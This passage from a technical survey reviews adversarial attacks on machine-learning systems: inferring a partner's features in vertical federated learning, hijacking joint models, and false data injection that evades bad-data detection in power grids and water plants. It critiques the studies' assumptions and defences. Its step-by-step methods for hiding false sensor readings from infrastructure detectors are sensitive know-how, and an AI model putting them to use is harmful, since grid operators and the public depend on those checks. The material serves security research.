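There are no results for the same attack with access to the complete run, so it is unknown how much the attack is weakened by not seeing the later frames. The simulations also apply the patch from the next frame, even though designing it took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A real robot would have moved on by then. The method is more realistic against a robot that repeats the same task, because the attacker can watch the start of one run and have the patch ready for the next.

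### Choosing when to attack

Attackers who want to avoid detection may alter only a few inputs, and they have to choose them without knowing whether better ones will come. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) formalises this problem. The attacker sees $n$ inputs one at a time and must attack $k$ of them successfully, where $k$ is much smaller than $n$. Each decision is final, because an input that has passed is no longer available.

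Predictive Attack can also concentrate its effect on a chosen period. Joe and colleagues changed the loss so that the model's outputs stayed correct for the first three quarters of a sequence and went wrong in the last quarter. In another version, they aimed for a sudden error in the steering angle, since a driver or safety system has less time to react to an abrupt turn than to a gradual drift. The difference between the largest and the average error in this version was about twice that of the ordinary attack.

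*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that forecasts electricity use minute by minute. The attacker has access to the model and a limited store of recent data, and uses the model's uncertainty to choose when to interfere. At each step, the attacker calculates a range that should contain the next value and compares its width with those of recent ranges. The attack increased the forecasting error by a factor of up to 2.42 while altering fewer than 10 per cent of the time steps.

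The attack may not have caused all of that increase. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say they choose moments when the model is confident, but their rule selects unusually wide ranges, which normally indicate that the model is unsure. They also measure the error only at the steps they attack, so the rule may pick out times when electricity use is hard to forecast even without interference. Measuring the error at the same steps without the perturbation would show how much of the increase the attack caused.

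## Inferring features held by another organisation

In the attacks on sensors and live signals, the attacker mostly estimated hidden values from other readings. When two organisations run a model together, the attacking organisation may also see the model's output. That output depends on the hidden values, so the attacker can try to work backwards to its partner's inputs.

*Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank deciding on credit card applications. The bank knows each applicant's age and income. A financial technology company knows how much the same people have on deposit and how often they shop online. Only the bank knows which past applications deserved approval. With vertical federated learning, the two companies can train one model on all four features without handing over their records.

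If the model is a neural network, each company usually runs its features through its own part of the network to produce an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises the features. Both companies send their embeddings to a coordinator, which joins them. The final part of the network turns the joined list into a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the scores add up to 1.

Systems differ in who sees these scores. In the example, the bank sees them and the technology company does not. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a system in which a server sends the scores to every participant. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a data supplier that is paid for each record but never sees a result.

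### Working backwards from a score

Luo and colleagues treat the bank as the attacker. It has the trained model and receives the scores, but encryption hides everything else the companies exchange. The bank wants to learn its partner's data. It has no need to trick the model, because it uses the model to make its own decisions.

Logistic regression is the simplest case. This model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score $v$ between 0 and 1. If $w_{\text{obs}}$ and $w_{\text{hid}}$ are the weights for the bank's features and its partner's, the bank can rearrange the formula to get

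$$w_{\text{hid}} \cdot x_{\text{hid}} = \ln\frac{v}{1-v} - w_{\text{obs}} \cdot x_{\text{obs}}$$

The bank knows every term on the right-hand side, so it can calculate the partner's feature exactly if there is only one. If the partner supplies several features, the bank learns only their weighted sum.

The weighted sum is enough for an attacker who wants to change the decision. A score of 0.9 means the total is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, above the decision boundary, so an attacker who sees the score knows exactly how far to shift their own features. In the earlier example with the sum of two inputs, the attacker needed an extra shift of about 1 because they lacked this information.

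A model with more possible answers reveals more. With $c$ answers, the bank can compare the scores in pairs and obtain $c-1$ equations, which are generally enough to recover up to $c-1$ hidden features exactly. Luo and colleagues work through a case with three answers, in which a 25-year-old with an income of 2,000 receives scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. For the deposit $d$ and the number of online purchases $s$, this gives

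$$0.0003\,d + 0.01\,s = 2.434, \qquad -0.0002\,d + 0.03\,s = -1.511$$

The solution is a deposit of about 8,012 and 3.05 purchases. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the error comes from rounding. In a test on a dataset with 11 classes, the method recovered ten hidden features without error.

### Training an estimator without the true values

A neural network is much harder to invert, because many different hidden values can lead to the same scores. For this case Luo and colleagues propose the generative regression network, which learns from many predictions at once:

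1. The bank collects its own features and the model's scores for many applicants.
2. For each applicant, it feeds its own features and some random numbers, one for each hidden feature, into an estimator $S$. The estimator outputs a guess at the hidden features.
3. The bank adds the guess to its own features and runs the completed record through the shared model.
4. It compares the resulting scores with the real ones.
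5. It adjusts $S$ to reduce the difference, leaving the shared model unchanged, and repeats the process.

In symbols, the bank solves

$$\min_{S}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell\Big(f\big(x_{\text{obs}}^{t},\, S(x_{\text{obs}}^{t}, r^{t})\big),\; v^{t}\Big) + \Omega(S)$$

where $f$ is the shared model, $r^t$ the random numbers for applicant $t$, $v^t$ the real scores, and $\ell$ the difference between two sets of scores. The term $\Omega(S)$ penalises guesses that vary too widely. If the real score is 0.7 and the completed record produces 0.5, for instance, the gap of 0.2 drives the adjustment.

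The attacker in the wearable-sensor experiment needed complete recordings of other people to train an estimator. The bank doesn't need any true values of the hidden features, because it can use the shared model in place of such examples. The bank can also collect predictions for weeks, and Luo and colleagues found that more predictions generally improved the estimates.

However, this training penalises $S$ only for errors in the score. If a large deposit and frequent shopping both raise the score, $S$ can overestimate one and underestimate the other without penalty, as long as the errors cancel out. The only constraint on these errors is that the same estimator has to fit applicants of all ages and incomes. They matter to a bank that wants its partner's data, but less to someone who wants to steer the model, since they leave its output unchanged.

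$S$ also does not take the scores as input. Two applicants with the same age and income therefore get the same estimate, apart from the effect of the random numbers, even if the model scored them very differently. The bank uses the scores only to learn how the hidden features usually relate to its own features. Adding the score as an input to $S$ might well improve the estimates.

### How close the estimates came

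Luo and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets, covering bank marketing, credit cards, faults in electric drives and the popularity of news articles. Each dataset had 30,000 to 58,509 records and 20 to 59 features. The researchers scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and hid 10 to 60 per cent of them. The errors grew as they hid more features, but even at 60 per cent the estimates were much better than random guesses.

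The estimates were most accurate when the shared model was a neural network. Luo and colleagues suggest that its more complicated decision boundaries leave fewer hidden values that fit the scores. To attack random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no usable gradient, they first trained a neural network to imitate the forest.

Parts of the method were removed one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows the mean squared error per feature for logistic regression on the bank marketing data, with 40 per cent of the features hidden.

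| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.122 |
| Without the penalty on widely varying guesses | 0.147 |
| Without random numbers | 0.151 |
| Without the bank's own features | 0.171 |
| Random guesses | 0.246 |
| No estimator, hidden values fitted directly to the scores | 0.286 |

Random guesses are a weak comparison because their own spread adds to the error, so an attacker who always guessed 0.5 would do better. That attacker's mean squared error would be about 0.16 or 0.18, depending on which of the two kinds of random guess the table uses. The full method reduces that by a quarter to a third. Its typical error is still about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so in this test the bank learned something about its partner's customers but could not reconstruct their records.

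Results for individual features varied widely around the average. Features that correlated strongly with the bank's own data and with the scores were easier to recover. The estimator can learn little from the scores about a feature that hardly affects them.

### Replacing one company's contribution

The technology company has more reason than the bank to change a decision, for example if someone pays it to get loans approved. *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies such a participant, which supplies only features but can see the scores and send any embedding it likes.

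In the replay attack, the attacking company looks for customers whom the model confidently approves and stores its own embeddings for them. For a weak applicant, it then sends one of these stored embeddings instead of the applicant's own.

Their generation attack builds a stronger embedding by trial and error. The company starts with a list of zeros and picks a customer from the class it wants to change. It raises one number in the list slightly, then lowers it slightly, and compares the scores to decide which way to move that number. It repeats this with another randomly chosen customer and number, using up to 300 queries. The finished embedding can replace that of any customer in the class. The company has to prepare it in advance, because a lender may allow only one application in a given period.

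The generation attack averages over the hidden features. Each trial combines the new embedding with the bank's real embedding for a different customer, so the new embedding has to work for many customers. This is the expected-loss attack with real samples, which the attacker never sees, instead of estimated ones.

The generation attack succeeded almost 99 per cent of the time on two tabular datasets and a set of film reviews, all with two classes, once the attacker held more than 30 per cent of the features. On images of digits and everyday objects, the attacker needed more than half of each image for a considerable success rate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that half an image is less useful than a complete column of a table. They set no limit on how far the new embedding may differ from a normal one, which probably helps it to outweigh what the bank sends.

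An attacker with few features can make the model more sensitive to them during training. Qiu and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the attacker's embeddings for 1 per cent of the training examples in the target class. When the attacker held half of each CIFAR-10 image, this raised the success rate of the generation attack from nearly 60 to over 90 per cent. On one two-class task, an attacker using this method with only 10 per cent of the features succeeded nearly 90 per cent of the time.

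### Choosing which participants to corrupt

The attacker in Yao and colleagues' study is an outsider who intercepts messages between the participants and the server. The attacker can choose which participants' embeddings to alter, but can target only a few participants and change their embeddings only by a limited amount.

For a given choice, the attacker tries many small random changes to the intercepted embeddings of a single record and moves towards those that bring the scores closer to the goal. The server uses the other participants' true embeddings to compute every answer, so the attacker neither reconstructs their features nor averages over them. The perturbation therefore suits the actual hidden values, as in a clairvoyant attack, although the attacker never learns them.

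The attack requires many queries per record. Yao and colleagues allow up to 2,000, arguing that a system may accept repeated queries in case messages get lost. A bank would probably notice if someone scored the same application 2,000 times, and a strict limit on repeats would remove much of the attacker's advantage.

The attacker treats the choice of participants as a bandit problem, in which each possible group has an unknown success rate that the attacker estimates by trying the attack on batches of records. A standard method, Thompson sampling, keeps an estimate of each group's success rate and a range of uncertainty around it. In each round, it draws a random value from each group's range and tries the group with the highest draw. Groups that the attacker has rarely tried have wide ranges, so they can still produce the highest draw.

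With 28 participants, there are 3,276 ways to corrupt three of them, and trying them all takes too long. Yao and colleagues therefore drop groups whose best results so far fall short of the current best group's average. In their tests, the attacker settled on the best group faster than with ordinary Thompson sampling. Targeted attacks succeeded 38 to 99 per cent of the time on six datasets, and corrupting the best group worked far better than corrupting others. An attacker could use the same approach to discover that the ankle device is the most valuable in the activity classifier, without training any single-device networks.

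### Tampering without seeing any predictions

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' study is a data supplier that cannot make queries because it never sees a result. It does receive gradients while the companies train the model, and earlier research has shown that a participant can use these gradients to infer some of the training labels. In the experiments, the attacker knows 10 per cent of the labels.

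The supplier uses these to train a substitute for the final part of the network, which predicts the label from the supplier's embedding alone. It then looks for one change to its data and one to its own part of the network that together make the substitute predict the wrong labels while keeping the embedding close to its normal value. The supplier applies the same changes to every record it chooses to attack.

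This attack ignores the hidden features, since the substitute has no input for them. It still reduced accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points across four datasets. For credit card fraud, accuracy fell from 98 to 49 per cent, and for bank marketing from 75 to 54 per cent. The supplier is far from controlling the results, because both tasks have two possible answers and an attacker who could reverse every decision would bring accuracy close to zero.

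Three existing detectors, which look for unusual embeddings, caught only 29 per cent of the tampered records on average. Huang and colleagues propose checking the supplier's calculations instead. Protected hardware at the supplier repeats a random sample of them, using data and a model that match registered versions. If the supplier tampers with 5.4 per cent of the records, about 166 random checks have a 99.99 per cent chance of including at least one tampered record.

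### Estimating the hidden part and then attacking

None of these three attacks reconstructs the hidden features before choosing a change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-Fraudster*, do combine the two steps. Their data are graphs, in which links connect items such as bank customers who have made transactions with each other. The attacker can add or remove a single link in its own part of the graph, with the aim of changing the classification of one item. The attack has four steps:

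1. The attacker trains a generative regression network to estimate the other participants' embeddings, using its own embeddings and the server's scores.
2. It trains a copy of the server's model on the estimated embeddings and the real scores.
3. It uses the copy's gradient to find a small change to the joined embedding that would cause a wrong answer.
4. It keeps its own part of the changed embedding as a goal, and picks the link that moves its real embedding closest to that goal.

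This is a plug-in attack with estimated embeddings. The attacker does not recover the original features, but needs only the embeddings because the server never uses the features directly.

The table shows the model's accuracy when two participants share the data. The third column is for the better of two older attacks, which Chen and colleagues adapted by training a substitute model on the attacker's own data and the server's scores.

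| Dataset | No attack | Better of two attacks without an estimate | *Graph-Fraudster* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.9% | 54.1% | 43.5% |
| Cora_ML | 80.9% | 60.0% | 48.0% |
| Citeseer | 62.9% | 49.6% | 37.6% |
| Pol.Blogs | 92.3% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| Pubmed | 71.8% | 38.1% | 34.4% |

*Graph-Fraudster* lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 12 percentage points. Better knowledge of the other participant's contribution may explain this, but the attacks also differ in how they choose the link. The comparison includes no attacker who knows the true embeddings, so it doesn't show how much errors in the estimate weaken the attack.

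Chen and colleagues let the attacker see only the server's scores, but the first step, training the estimator as they describe, requires gradients from the server's model. A real attacker would have to approximate those gradients with many extra queries.

### Hiding the exact scores

The companies could try to protect the hidden features by making the scores less precise. Rounding the scores to one decimal place defeats the equation-solving method, but Luo and colleagues found that it hardly affects the generative regression network, which relies only on the general pattern.

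Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVEE*, propose a stronger distortion that keeps the scores in the same order. The coordinator replaces each score $c_j$ with

$$p_j = c_j\,(1 + \sigma u_j) - \frac{2}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the distortion. The random number $u_j$ depends on the score's rank. With three classes, it lies between 0 and 1/3 for the lowest score, between 1/3 and 2/3 for the middle one, and between 2/3 and 1 for the highest. Larger scores therefore always get a larger boost. At $\sigma = 4.8$, the bank's scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049 might become 3.53, −0.38 and −0.59.

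The defence doesn't change the predicted class, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. However, the new numbers are no longer probabilities. A bank can still use them to find the most likely answer, but not to set interest rates by the probability of default. Madabushi and colleagues leave tasks that need reliable probabilities to future work.

The table shows the reconstruction error of the generative regression network at the middle of three attack strengths. The last column is for a version with a separate distortion strength for each class.

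| Dataset | No defence | Rounding to one decimal | PRIVEE-U | PRIVEE-U+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.103 | 0.106 | 20.5 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 10.9 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 1.57 | 2.38 |
| Drive Diagnosis | 0.133 | 0.143 | 16.1 | 2.40 |
| Adult Income | 0.232 | 0.229 | 6.55 | 3.91 |

These large errors exaggerate the protection. If the features lie between 0 and 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. An error of 20 therefore indicates no more protection than an error of 0.25, because the attacker could discard the estimate and guess 0.5. The scale of the errors is also uncertain. Madabushi and colleagues report errors above 20 for a second attack whose estimates they keep between 0 and 1, which is impossible if the true features lie in the same range.

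The large errors probably arise because the attacks fit their estimates directly to the distorted scores. No input can make the model output a score of 3.53, so the estimates drift to extreme values. An attacker who knows how the defence works would not do this. Madabushi and colleagues assume that the formula and $\sigma$ are public, and show that each released number limits the original score to a range. In the bank's example, the highest score must lie between 0.82 and 0.90, given the three ranges and that the scores add up to 1. That is much less precise than 0.867, but the generative regression network still worked with scores rounded to one decimal place.

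Repeated queries narrow the range further. The coordinator draws new random numbers for each query, and the lowest of many releases comes close to the lowest possible value, from which the attacker can calculate the original score. The expected error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries. Madabushi and colleagues therefore recommend limiting repeated queries, and note that the defence fails if the coordinator works with the attacker.

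### An attacker who does not need the scores

Madabushi and colleagues did not test PRIVEE against an attacker who relies only on correlations between features. PRIVEE should not affect such an attack, because it changes what the model releases but not those correlations. If the bank obtained complete records of other people, it could train an ordinary estimator on them without using the model's scores, as the attacker did with the wearable sensors.

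Even the generative regression network needs the scores only for training. A bank that trained its estimator before the coordinator introduced PRIVEE could keep using it for new applicants, because the estimator takes only the bank's own features and random numbers as input. The defence would not affect the attack by the data supplier that tampers with its embeddings. The attacks by Qiu and by Yao use scores to guide their searches, so PRIVEE's distortion would slow them down, but the attacker could still see whether the predicted class had changed.

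To address correlation, Luo and colleagues suggest that, before they start, the companies use encrypted computation to measure how closely their features are related and leave out any feature that the other company could easily predict from its own. Such features are partly redundant, so the model might lose little accuracy without them.

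## Keeping false readings consistent with measurements the attacker cannot change

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker had only one model to mislead. Attackers on a power grid or a water plant also have to get past bad-data detection, a classifier that labels each set of readings normal or abnormal. Their false readings have to mislead the operator and still agree with the readings from sensors they cannot alter.

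### Checking readings against one another

A power grid consists of junctions, called buses, and the lines between them. To run it safely, operators need to know its state, which in a simplified model is the voltage angle at each bus. The angle describes how far the bus's alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Operators can therefore estimate the angles from meter readings, using the linear model

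$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ contains the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles, and $e$ the meters' random errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which buses the lines connect and on each line's electrical properties. A grid normally has more meters than unknown angles, and this surplus makes a check possible.

The operator's software looks for the state $\hat{x}$ whose predicted readings $H\hat{x}$ come closest to the real ones. The differences that remain are the residual. If every meter has the same error variance $\sigma^2$, the residual is

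$$r = z - H\hat{x} = Sz, \qquad S = I - H(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top$$

Bad-data detection adds up the squares of these differences, divides the sum by $\sigma^2$, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. If the meter errors are normally distributed, this result has a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can pick a threshold that genuine readings exceed only, say, 5 per cent of the time.

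Consider three buses, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines with one meter on each. The meters show a flow of 3 units from A to B, 2 from B to C and 5 from A to C. These readings are consistent because the angle difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. If an attacker raises the A–C reading to 6, the closest consistent flows are 3.33, 2.33 and 5.67, so each reading differs from its fitted value by a third of a unit. With a typical meter error of 0.1, the test result is about 33, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84.

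### False readings that describe a possible grid

The attacker can avoid the alarm by also raising the A–B reading from 3 to 4. The flows are then 4, 2 and 6, which agree exactly. The operator sees a plausible but false state of the grid, and the unaltered B–C reading appears to confirm it.

In general, the attacker picks a false change $c$ in the state and adds $Hc$ to the readings. Because $SH = 0$,

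$$S(z + Hc) = Sz + SHc = Sz$$

The estimated state shifts by $c$, but the residual does not change because the false readings keep the original meter errors. The false readings therefore pass the test whenever the genuine readings would have passed. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter published this result in 2011.

The size of a coordinated change does not affect the residual test. In the triangle, a coordinated change of 50 does not set off the alarm, even though raising one reading by 0.5 does. A range check would catch the larger change.

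The attacker doesn't need to see any readings either, because $Hc$ depends only on $H$ and $c$. But the attacker doesn't have $H$, because operators guard the layout and line data of their grids. The attacker therefore doesn't know how the readings relate to one another, and may not see all of them. The full alternating-current model is nonlinear, so the right change also depends on the present state of the grid, which the attacker has to know or estimate.

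Meters that the attacker cannot alter limit the choice of $c$. If $H_p$ contains the rows of $H$ that belong to those meters, a change leaves no trace only if

$$H_p\, c = 0$$

In the triangle, an attacker who can alter only the A–C meter cannot change its reading and keep it consistent with the protected meters. An attacker who can alter two meters can shift the estimated state along only one direction. Each additional protected meter removes another direction if it adds new information.

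### A small change is not always a consistent one

Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, relied on small changes to stay hidden when they attacked a network that identifies the cause of a disturbance. The network uses 34 milliseconds of voltage readings from three places on a simulated nine-bus grid to classify the disturbance as a line being switched on, a capacitor bank being switched on, or a fault. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time without an attack.

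The attacker does not know this network, so they train a substitute on 150 past events and take a single gradient step. With a limit of 0.07 on readings scaled from 0 to 1, 76 per cent of the altered recordings misled the real network. Niazazari and Livani also varied the number of compromised locations, using a limit of 0.1. Success rose with each additional location and was much higher with all three. Attacks near the edge of the grid, such as at bus 4, were less successful.

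Niazazari and Livani argue that bad-data detection would probably miss such small changes, but they report no test of this. A gradient step moves each reading in the direction that misleads the classifier, and the resulting readings may be physically impossible. An attack on one or two locations is the most likely to create a contradiction, because the remaining locations still send true voltages. Niazazari and Livani measured how write access affects misclassification, but not how many attacks would pass a consistency check.

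### Learning the relation from past readings

An attacker without $H$ can try to learn it from past readings, which are all consistent with it. *Exposing Cyber-Physical System Weaknesses by Implicitly Learning their Underlying Models* (Costilla-Enriquez and Weng, 2021) uses an autoencoder in place of the operator's state estimator. The estimator turns a set of readings into the nearest set that the grid could produce, and an autoencoder trained on genuine readings learns to return something close to that. The attacker can therefore use the difference between the autoencoder's input and output as a substitute for the residual, which the attacker cannot calculate.

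The generator of a GAN then alters the real readings to produce the false ones. It is trained to make readings that resemble past data, that the autoencoder can reproduce closely, and that differ enough from the real ones to mislead the operator. The attacker in this study can read and replace all the measurements, so only the grid model is hidden.

Costilla-Enriquez and Weng tested the method on simulated grids, using a year of hourly demand. The table shows how often the false readings passed the residual test, with the threshold set so that genuine readings should pass about 95 per cent of the time.

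| Number of buses | With the autoencoder | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 95.5% | 63.7% |
| 14 | 95.7% | 81.1% |
| 57 | 89.3% | 61.0% |
| 118 | 97.0% | 54.3% |
| 300 | 91.0% | 70.6% |

The right-hand column appears to conflict with their theory. They prove that the generator's output converges to the distribution of real readings, and conclude that the false readings will pass the operator's test. This is true of a perfect generator, since readings with exactly the right distribution also have the right residuals. But the test measures errors against the noise of the meters, which is tiny compared with the readings, so a generator can fail even when its errors are too small to see on a chart. The autoencoder helps because it penalises the errors that the test detects.

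Learned attacks can also look more ordinary than exact ones. On the nine-bus grid, an older attack that used the true model left no residual but pushed two readings far outside their historical range. The learned attack kept its readings in or very near that range.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

In *Guaranteed False Data Injection Attack Without Physical Model*, Xiao, Costilla-Enriquez and Weng (2025) refined this method and claimed a stronger guarantee, that the residuals of the false readings follow the same chi-squared distribution as those of genuine readings. The false readings would then be exactly as likely as genuine ones to pass a residual test.

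Their main change is to give the autoencoder's compressed code as many numbers as the grid has independent states. A 14-bus grid with a meter on each of its 20 lines has 13 unknown angles, so the code has 13 numbers. A shorter code cannot reproduce the readings, while a longer one can also copy meter noise. In their tests, the reconstruction error fell close to zero when the code had about 13 numbers. The attacker needs to know the number of states, which is much easier to learn than $H$.

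A linear autoencoder learns the $n$ directions in which the data vary most. If the genuine variation is large compared with the noise, these are the directions that $H$ allows, so the network recovers the set of possible readings without recovering $H$ itself.

The proof of the guarantee needs more than this. Xiao and colleagues assume that the readings follow a normal distribution with covariance $(\delta^2+\sigma^2)I$, where $\delta^2$ is the genuine variation in each reading and $\sigma^2$ the noise. This makes the readings independent of one another. But if $z = Hx + e$, their covariance is

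$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = H\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,H^\top + \sigma^2 I$$

The first term has rank at most $n$ and $\delta^2 I$ has rank $m$, so the two cannot be equal when there are more meters than states. In the triangle, three independent flows would almost never satisfy the rule that two of them add up to the third, so a grid that met the assumption would constantly set off its own alarm.

The assumption matters because the proof builds on it. Xiao and colleagues derive that a GAN alone produces residuals that are too large, by a factor of $(\delta^2+\sigma^2)/\sigma^2$, and that an autoencoder alone produces residuals that are too small, by a factor of $n/m$. The first result describes a generator that has learned how much each reading varies but nothing about how the readings fit together. They then choose a weight $\lambda$ for the autoencoder so that the two errors balance:

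$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{\delta^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{n}{m} = 1$$

The proof assumes without argument that joint training averages the two distributions in this way. The published weight also doesn't quite follow from the equation. Solving it gives $\lambda = \delta^2 m / (\sigma^2(m-n))$, but the paper has $n-1$ in place of $m-n$.

The guarantee is therefore not established for a real grid, or even for the linear model it starts from. However, in simulations on 11 test grids, about 97 per cent of the method's false readings passed a test that genuine readings should pass 97 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for older methods. The residuals also had nearly the right distribution, which would make the attack harder for an operator to notice by studying them over a longer period.

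These simulations used linear power flow and added random noise, so they largely satisfy the conditions that the chi-squared test relies on. Xiao and colleagues also tested two grids with the full alternating-current model. The residuals were still close to the expected distribution, but the fit was worse. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the limits of an ordinary autoencoder in a nonlinear system.

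The learned relation can also become outdated. Removing a line from the 57-bus grid changed $H$, and the attack worked again after Xiao and colleagues retrained it on readings taken after the change. An attacker would first have to collect those readings. In a separate test on the same grid, the pass rate settled at around 95 per cent once the attacker had 1,750 past sets of readings.

Most of these experiments let the attacker alter every measurement. When Xiao and colleagues stopped the attacker from altering randomly chosen measurements, the pass rate dropped as the number of protected measurements grew.

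### Attacking a grid through a few of its sensors

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, from November 2026, gives the attacker much less access. In the simulated grid, only 87 of the 300 buses have sensors. The attacker can read and alter the compromised sensors but knows nothing about the other sensors, the grid's layout or the operator's detectors.

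The attacker uses past readings from the compromised sensors to learn two approximate relations, one between active power and voltage angle and the other between reactive power and voltage magnitude. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and helps maintain the voltage. Treating these as two separate linear relations is a standard simplification in power engineering. The attacker then trains a generative model to produce false readings that follow the learned relations and resemble past data.

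The attacker never estimates what the protected sensors will show. Instead, the attack relies on the contradictions being small. In the linear approximation, the altered readings differ from the true ones by

$$a = Hc + q_1 + q_2 + q_3$$

Since $SH = 0$, only the three errors $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ add to the residual. The first comes from mistakes in the learned relations. The second is the change that protected sensors should have shown but didn't, because the attacker could not alter them. The third arises where the generator departs from the relations it should follow.

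The researchers tested the attack against the chi-squared test and ten learned detectors, including random forests, recurrent networks and networks that use the grid's layout. They set the learned detectors to raise a false alarm in about 5 per cent of normal hours. Load misperception measures how wrongly the operator sees the distribution of demand. It is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at all the buses, divided by total demand.

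| Compromised sensors | Evasion of learned detectors | Evasion of chi-squared test | Load misperception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (10%) | 82.4% | 82.5% | 16.1% |
| 26 (30%) | 87.9% | 86.8% | 19.7% |
| 52 (60%) | 88.6% | 87.9% | 22.8% |
| 87 (100%) | 78.3% | 76.7% | 30.6% |

On average over the four levels, the attack evaded the learned detectors 84.28 per cent of the time and caused a load misperception of 22.31 per cent, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Most of this error was demand shown at the wrong buses. Total demand was off by only about 15 megawatts in either direction, so a check on the total would reveal little.

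Each increase in access increased the damage but did not always make the attack harder to detect. When the attacker controls all 87 sensors, no protected sensor remains to conflict with the false readings, and $q_2$ disappears, but evasion was lowest in this case. The attack also distorts the state most here, so errors in the learned relations probably outweigh the benefit of having no untouched sensors.

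Another attack in the same comparison generates a complete set of realistic readings without looking at the current ones. It passed the chi-squared test 95.8 per cent of the time when it could replace every reading, but never when it could replace only 10, 30 or 60 per cent of the sensors. It failed in those cases because its generated readings described a different moment from the real ones it could not change. Even with full access, it evaded the learned detectors only 11.7 per cent of the time, so readings that pass a residual test can still look abnormal in other ways.

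Detectors that received features based on the physics of the grid were much better at catching cruder attacks. The strongest of them missed an average of 10.8 per cent of attack hours across all eight attacks in the study. It missed 73.8 per cent of those from the physics-constrained attack, even though the detectors had trained on labelled examples of that attack.

At an evasion rate of 84 per cent per hour, an average detector would still raise about four alarms over a full day, compared with about one expected in normal operation. An operator who tracked the number of alarms might notice the increase, though the study does not test this.

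The results also come from a single simulated grid. Total demand followed a year of real data from a US grid operator, but the researchers generated the demand at each bus artificially. They state that their method is not guaranteed to evade bad-data detection. A real grid has equipment changes, faulty meters and operators with other sources of information, so these percentages don't show how well an attack on one would work.

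### What an attacker gains by reading the other sensors

The grid attacker sees only the sensors they can alter. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured what happens when the attacker can also read the sensors they cannot alter. Their attacker has already disturbed a water distribution system, for example by tampering with a pump, and wants to hide the effects.

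The detector is an autoencoder trained on normal operation. It raises an alarm when it cannot reproduce the current readings closely enough, so it is a learned version of the residual test. Erba and colleagues tested it on a simulated network with 43 sensors and a real test plant in Singapore with 82. When the attack was not concealed, the detector flagged 60 per cent of the attack period in the simulated network and 68 per cent in the test plant.

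One study compared three ways of hiding an attack from a detector. In the first, the attacker replays readings from an earlier day. In the second, an iterative attack, the attacker has a copy of the detector, finds the reading that the detector reproduces worst, and tries other normal values for that reading until the detector would not raise an alarm. In the third, the attacker doesn't know the detector but passes the disturbed readings through their own autoencoder, which makes the readings look normal.

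Replay worked best when the attacker could replace every reading, reducing detection to zero in the simulated network and to 7 per cent in the test plant. The table shows the results for an attacker who could alter only the sensors connected to one local controller.

| Method | Detected, simulated network | Detected, test plant |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | 36% | 64% |
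| Iterative attack with a copy of the detector | 34% | 12% |
| Autoencoder, reads all sensors | 34% | 36% |
| Autoencoder, reads only the compromised sensors | 39% | 45% |

Replay became much less effective in the test plant, because old readings from one controller no longer matched current readings from the others. In other tests on the simulated network, replaying readings from selected sensors in different places made detection more likely than no concealment, unless the attacker controlled nearly all the sensors. Replay worked better on that network with the sensors of a single controller, perhaps because their readings mainly have to match one another.

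In the last two rows, the attacker alters the same sensors and differs only in whether it can read the others. Without those readings, the autoencoder attack lost about a fifth of its effect in the simulated network and more than a quarter in the test plant. Hiding the readings therefore gave some protection, but the attacker could still conceal a good part of the disturbance using only the compromised sensors.

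The iterative attack probably has to change when the attacker can read only the compromised sensors, although Erba and colleagues say it does not. To test whether a new value would stop the alarm, the attacker has to run the copied detector, which needs a complete set of readings. An attacker who cannot see the other sensors would have to estimate their readings first, and the published 12 per cent does not account for errors in those estimates.

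Erba and colleagues also ran the attacks live in the test plant, where the attacker controlled all the readings. The detector caught four of five disturbances when the attacker did not conceal them, and none when the attacker used either the iterative attack or the autoencoder. The autoencoder took about five milliseconds to produce each set of readings, while the plant recorded one every ten seconds.

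### When the detector has a memory

A moving vehicle adds another constraint. Its software predicts the next reading from its earlier estimates, so a false reading has to fit what came before as well as what the other sensors show now. In a linear system, a false shift $c_k$ at step $k$ stays hidden only if it continues as a real movement would:

$$c_{k+1} = A\,c_k$$

where $A$ describes how the vehicle's state develops from one step to the next. An attacker who reports that a car is drifting has to keep reporting positions that a drifting car would pass through.

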